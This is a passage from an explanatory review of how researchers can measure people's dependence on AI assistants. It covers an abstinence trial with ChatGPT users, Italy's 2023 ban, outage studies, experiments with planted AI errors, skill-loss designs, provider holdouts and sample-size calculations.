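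Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical users would feel less lonely without AI because an assistant replaces small exchanges with other people. In 7.7% of written answers, people in the two-week group mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

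The results most relevant to dependence are that, on average, people did not feel significantly worse without AI or work different hours. The trial didn't measure output, so they may still have got less done, and the averages could hide a few people who struggled badly. The trial also didn't test skill. At follow-up, the two-week group felt more competent than the one-day group, but that is weak evidence of how well they could do any particular task.

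Participants reported all these outcomes themselves, and they all knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel less isolated and answer accordingly. Having the comparison group give up AI for a day reduces this problem but can't remove it.

### What a log would have shown

In this trial, the age of a person's ChatGPT account predicted how much a break reduced their loneliness, but the time they spent on AI each day did not. Zhao and colleagues think AI may become a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so a break changes more of their day. Analysts often treat heavy use as a warning sign, but picking out the heaviest users in this trial would not have identified the people whose loneliness fell most.

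The contrast between daily time and account age is uncertain. Judging by the p-values, the estimate for daily time could be off by about 0.09 in either direction, almost as much as the estimate for account age itself (0.11). Daily time was also self-reported, and all participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial did not cover lighter users. The trial did not assign account age at random, so that result may reflect who signed up early rather than how long they have used AI.

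People's reports of their habits also differed from the logs. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. Of those who answered the follow-up survey, 326 also shared their ChatGPT usage data, which showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or minutes.

People may have overestimated how much they had cut down, or they may have cut down on other assistants, which ChatGPT's records don't cover. The estimate from the logs also suggested a reduction, and it was too imprecise to contradict the reports. Still, a researcher with only the survey would have concluded that people's habits had changed lastingly, which the usage data do not confirm.

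### Who never joined and who left

Participants had to agree to abstain for $40 a week. A freelance programmer who would lose far more income than that would refuse, and so would someone who panics at the thought of two weeks without ChatGPT. The trial therefore probably missed many of the most dependent users.

A small diary study shows how this can happen. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to work without AI for four days. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

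Randomly varying the payment, as with donated chats, would show how much this matters. The price someone asks for is by itself a poor measure of dependence, because a busy lawyer may ask for more than a student who needs AI just as much.

Drop-out was also a problem. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, which had much less money at stake. At follow-up, 442 of the original 625 people answered (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group). The true effect at follow-up would be about 0.06 instead of 0.16 if the missing people in the one-day group were 0.3 standard deviations less lonely than those who answered, after adjusting for loneliness at the start, and the missing people in the two-week group were no different from those who answered. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the end-of-trial results to account for drop-out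 and got similar estimates.

### Bans and outages

When a government bans an assistant or a server fails, people lose access without agreeing to it, including those who would never give it up for $40. One such *natural experiment* took place in Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable from 31 March to 28 April 2023 because of a privacy dispute.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, examined the public work of 88,022 software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared changes in activity in Italy with those in France and Portugal, because a seasonal lull would affect all three countries. During Italy's ban, Italian developers' output, measured by new projects and contributions of code, was 6.4% lower than expected. Among the newest quarter of users, output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed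 no significant change.

The 6.4% drop is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If 30% of the developers had been using it and the others' output did not change, the users' output would have fallen by about 21%.

Some developers may have found a substitute. Bonabi and colleagues argue that rival chatbots were not yet available, though their list leaves out Bing Chat, which Microsoft had launched that February. The fall was similar in programming languages that GitHub's AI tool did and didn't support, so developers probably did not switch to that tool in large numbers. The results also held in the first week alone, before many people had likely found a way around the ban. Any switching these checks missed would make the estimated effect too small.

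Earlier research on the same ban, which Bonabi and colleagues discuss, compared the four days before it with the four days after. It found no overall effect, though less experienced developers' work improved. The later study's longer window is better suited to software projects, but it can't fully explain the conflicting results, because that study found a clear fall in output in the first week. The fall was also uneven, at about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth.

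A ban or an outage can show *disruption*, meaning how much worse things go when people lose a tool they have built into their work. This is some evidence of dependence, but losing any useful tool causes disruption. In the Korean diary study, the ten participants whose data were analysed put off tasks until the study was over, spent longer searching the web and settled for rougher English in their emails. Oh and colleagues caution against reading such gaps as a decline in skill, since people had organised their work around AI. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. Many investors evidently rely on ChatGPT, but they might still be able to read company news well without it.

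A short outage by itself can't show skill loss because we don't know how much the person would produce if they had never used AI. Suppose a new developer produces 100 lines of code a day with ChatGPT and 85 during the ban. If she would now produce 95 had she never used ChatGPT, she has lost skill, but if she would produce only 75, she has gained it. Her output during the ban is 85 lines either way. A few hours without AI also can't cause a loss that takes months to develop. Fortune (2026) reports on research with 26,811 Chinese pupils in which exam scores fell within six months of adopting AI and were lowest after two years.

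An outage is more informative when researchers know how people worked before they had AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and these failures served as unannounced tests of how agents worked without it.

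Agents who had used the assistant for about a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they had it. After three months of use, they were clearly faster during outages, which suggests that they had learned from it. The Polish endoscopists, by contrast, found fewer growths in examinations without AI after their clinics introduced it than before.

The call-centre result is based on rare outages, and agents seemed to gain more speed during them (15–25%) than when the assistant was working (10–15%). This is a reason for caution, because customers who wrote in during outages may have had simpler problems. Speed also doesn't show whether an agent solved those problems.

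The study is still relevant to transcripts because the agents who improved during outages were the ones who had followed the AI's suggestions most closely at the start, while those who often ignored them did not improve. An analyst who read a high acceptance rate as a sign of skill loss would have flagged the agents who improved. But the agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the ones who followed them may have been keener to learn anyway.

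### Testing overreliance

Researchers can study which wrong answers people accept by giving consenting users tasks with known answers. But if a good model gets 2% of these tasks wrong, collecting 1,000 wrong answers takes 50,000 tasks. Planting errors in the AI's answers takes far fewer tasks and lets researchers choose how common the errors are. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 577 people to use an AI that made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People who saw more errors used it less.

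Random assignment also offers a way to estimate strict overreliance without asking anyone for a first answer. Suppose that 1,000 people see a question with a wrong answer from the AI, and another 1,000 get the same question without AI. In the second group 70% answer correctly, but in the first only 30% do. Provided that the wrong answer never helps anyone get the question right, it misled 40 of every 70 people who would have been right alone:

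> strict overreliance = (70% − 30%) / 70% = 57%

People who know that a session contains planted errors will check more than usual. Researchers could instead ask users to consent to a few practice tasks over the next three months that may contain a planted error, and reveal each error as soon as the user submits the work. They should keep planted errors out of real requests, since a user might act on a wrong dose or tax deadline within minutes.

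Because the same sessions produce transcripts, researchers can check whether the signs analysts rely on, such as follow-up questions or requests for changes, predict who catches the error.

### Testing skill loss

For skill loss, researchers need to randomise two things, whether people use AI over a long period and whether they have it during the test. Suppose everyone scores about the same on a first test without AI. Half then use AI for six months and half do not, and the researchers randomly divide each half again for the final test:

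| | Final test without AI | Final test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six months with AI | 64 | 82 |
| Six months without AI | 70 | 78 |

Skill loss is the difference in the column without AI, 70 − 64 = 6 points. An outage would show only the top row, where regular users score 18 points lower without AI. But people who spent six months without AI also score 8 points lower without it than with it, because it is useful. Of the remaining 10 points, 6 are lost skill and 4 come from regular users having learned to get more out of the AI.

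The first test confirms that the groups started out alike and makes the final comparison more precise. A retest is just as important. If everyone works without AI for another two weeks and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1, the regular users mostly needed time to readjust. The tests should reward correct answers, and they should be supervised, as the in-person sessions were in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

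Few people would give up AI for six months. Researchers could instead ask participants to avoid it for only one skill. A translator, for example, could keep using AI for emails and invoices but translate contracts without it. An employer that is introducing AI in stages could randomly choose which teams get it first. The waiting teams would form a comparison group, and nobody would lose a tool they already have. The comparison ends when the waiting teams get AI, so the employer would have to delay their access long enough for a skill to fade in the teams already using it.

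### Testing healthy delegation

A claim of healthy delegation needs evidence about results, failures and what people want. Suppose an accounting firm lets AI process the invoices of a random half of its clients, and reviewers count the errors without knowing which invoices the AI processed. The firm should decide beforehand the highest error rate it would accept from the AI, say 3.5 errors per 100 invoices if its staff make 3. Otherwise, a study too small to detect a difference could be mistaken for proof that there is none.

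The firm then tests how well it copes with problems. On randomly chosen days, it switches the AI off or adds a faulty practice invoice to the pile. It records how long the staff take to notice, whether they correct the fault before payment, and how much work they finish that day.

Several months later, the firm shows staff and clients the results and asks whether they want to continue. They need to see the results first because people may be happy with an arrangement whose drawbacks they haven't noticed. A bookkeeper who can no longer reconcile accounts by hand might still want to continue because she has decided the skill isn't worth keeping. If she wants to keep the skill, only a test without AI can show whether she still has it.

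### Experiments a provider can run

An AI company can run larger and longer experiments than outsiders because it controls the product. In a *long-term holdout*, it launches a new feature but withholds it from a random 1% of users for a year. Because the feature is new, nobody loses anything they already had. The two groups have similar sign-up dates and tenure, and they are compared over the same calendar period, with the same model releases.

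The company must count everyone in the group they were originally assigned to, including people who have left. It also needs to test or survey a random sample of both groups, because the feature itself can change the logs. An automatic mode that needs fewer messages, for example, will make the logs look different even if users check the results just as carefully. The experiment shows only the effect of that feature, because people in both groups continue to use AI.

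A company can also leave the choice to users but influence it at random. In an *encouragement design*, half of all users, chosen by lot, see an invitation to try a guided mode that gives hints before answers. Suppose that 30% of those invited use the mode, compared with 5% of the others, and that the invited group later scores 0.02 standard deviations higher on a test without AI. The invitation changed what only 25% of people did, so the effect on them is larger than the average:

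> effect on people moved to use the mode = 0.02 / (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.08

The calculation assumes that the invitation affects scores only by getting people to use the mode. That assumption would fail if the message also reminded students to revise. The calculation also assumes that nobody avoids the mode because of the invitation, and that invited users don't affect the others, for instance by passing on hints to classmates. The 0.08 applies only to people whose choice the invitation changed, and the 70% who ignored it may include those who most needed to practise.

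AI providers have begun to test more than access to AI alone. In a randomised trial that OpenAI published, some students received ChatGPT, some received a critical-thinking exercise and some received both. Those who received both showed gains on the widest range of measures. The measures OpenAI describes assess the quality of students' answers. Finding out whether students lost skills would require testing them later without AI.

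### How many people a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two equal groups is:

> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² = 15.7 / effect²

The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The effect is measured in standard deviations, which the formula assumes are equal in both groups. The formula also assumes that researchers assign people individually, that nobody drops out, and that the analysis doesn't adjust for earlier scores.

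| Effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | About 175 |
| 0.10 | About 1,570 |
| 0.02 | About 39,200 |

The guided-mode experiment needs the sample size in the last row, even though the effect is 0.08 among people whose behavior it changes. If everyone had followed their assignment, about 2,450 people per group would have been enough. Because only a quarter of them changed what they did, the average effect is a quarter as large and the trial needs sixteen times as many people.

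A large provider can easily log 78,400 people but would find it much harder to test them. If one user in ten agrees to a supervised test, the company has to invite 784,000, and those who accept may not be typical. Using scores from an earlier test that correlate at 0.7 with the final scores would roughly halve the number of people needed. A drop-out rate of 20% would raise that number by a quarter, and assigning whole classes or teams together would raise it further.

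Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3. With the 500 people who finished, a simple comparison of final scores could reliably detect an effect of about 0.25. Surveying people five times made the estimates more precise, so an effect of 0.10 could be significant. But when a trial can only just detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, so a repeat might well find less than 0.10.

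Detecting rare outcomes also requires large trials. Suppose 3% of people can't cope with daily tasks during two weeks without AI, compared with 2% of a control group. Detecting that difference would take about 3,800 people per group. A trial of 625 people could easily miss it, even though 1% of a large provider's users is many people.

### Protecting participants and the result

Taking AI away can hurt people who are attached to it. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when companies shut down, restricted or altered an AI that people used as a companion. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately on the related Reddit forums. Several of these rose more when the company gave users little help with the transition.

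These averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary product change. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access completely or had already provoked a documented negative reaction. Upset users may also post more than others. Even so, the results are a good reason to screen out people in crisis, warn participants in advance and give them someone to contact. People who use AI to manage a disability should not have to give it up for a study.

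Participants must also be able to stop. Oh and colleagues told theirs that they could quit at any time. A bonus that depends on full compliance may keep a struggling participant in the trial, whereas paying for each completed day puts less pressure on them to stay. Screening and the freedom to quit also remove some of the people in whom dependence would be most visible, so researchers should report how many people they screened out and why each participant quit.

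Switching to another assistant is harder to prevent. The extension in the two-week trial blocked other assistants in Chrome, but on a phone it could detect only ChatGPT use, so the researchers had to trust participants about other assistants there. A provider's logs would not show such switching, so researchers should measure use of all assistants in both groups, preferably with records from participants' devices.

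Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results, makes it harder to choose whichever analysis looks best. Zhao and colleagues preregistered a comparison of final scores adjusted for starting scores, but their main analysis used all five surveys. They disclosed the change, which readers can check against the public plan, and report that a version of the original analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction.

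The provider should not be able to suppress the result. According to a court filing described by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 study by Meta reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped further work and dismissed the findings as biased by media coverage. LegalReader reports that Meta's spokesman replied that the study was a pilot to test whether its design could overcome participants' expectations, and that the design had failed to do so.

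That is a fair concern about any deactivation experiment, including the one with ChatGPT users, but outsiders can't assess it until a study is published. In written answers to the US Senate, Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, said that company lawyers had ruled out whole studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta.

The two-week trial shows that researchers can restrict access to AI without a provider's permission. The study used its own blocking software. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Holdouts and encouragement designs need the provider's cooperation. For those, outside researchers should hold a copy of the random assignments and have a contractual right to publish whatever they find.
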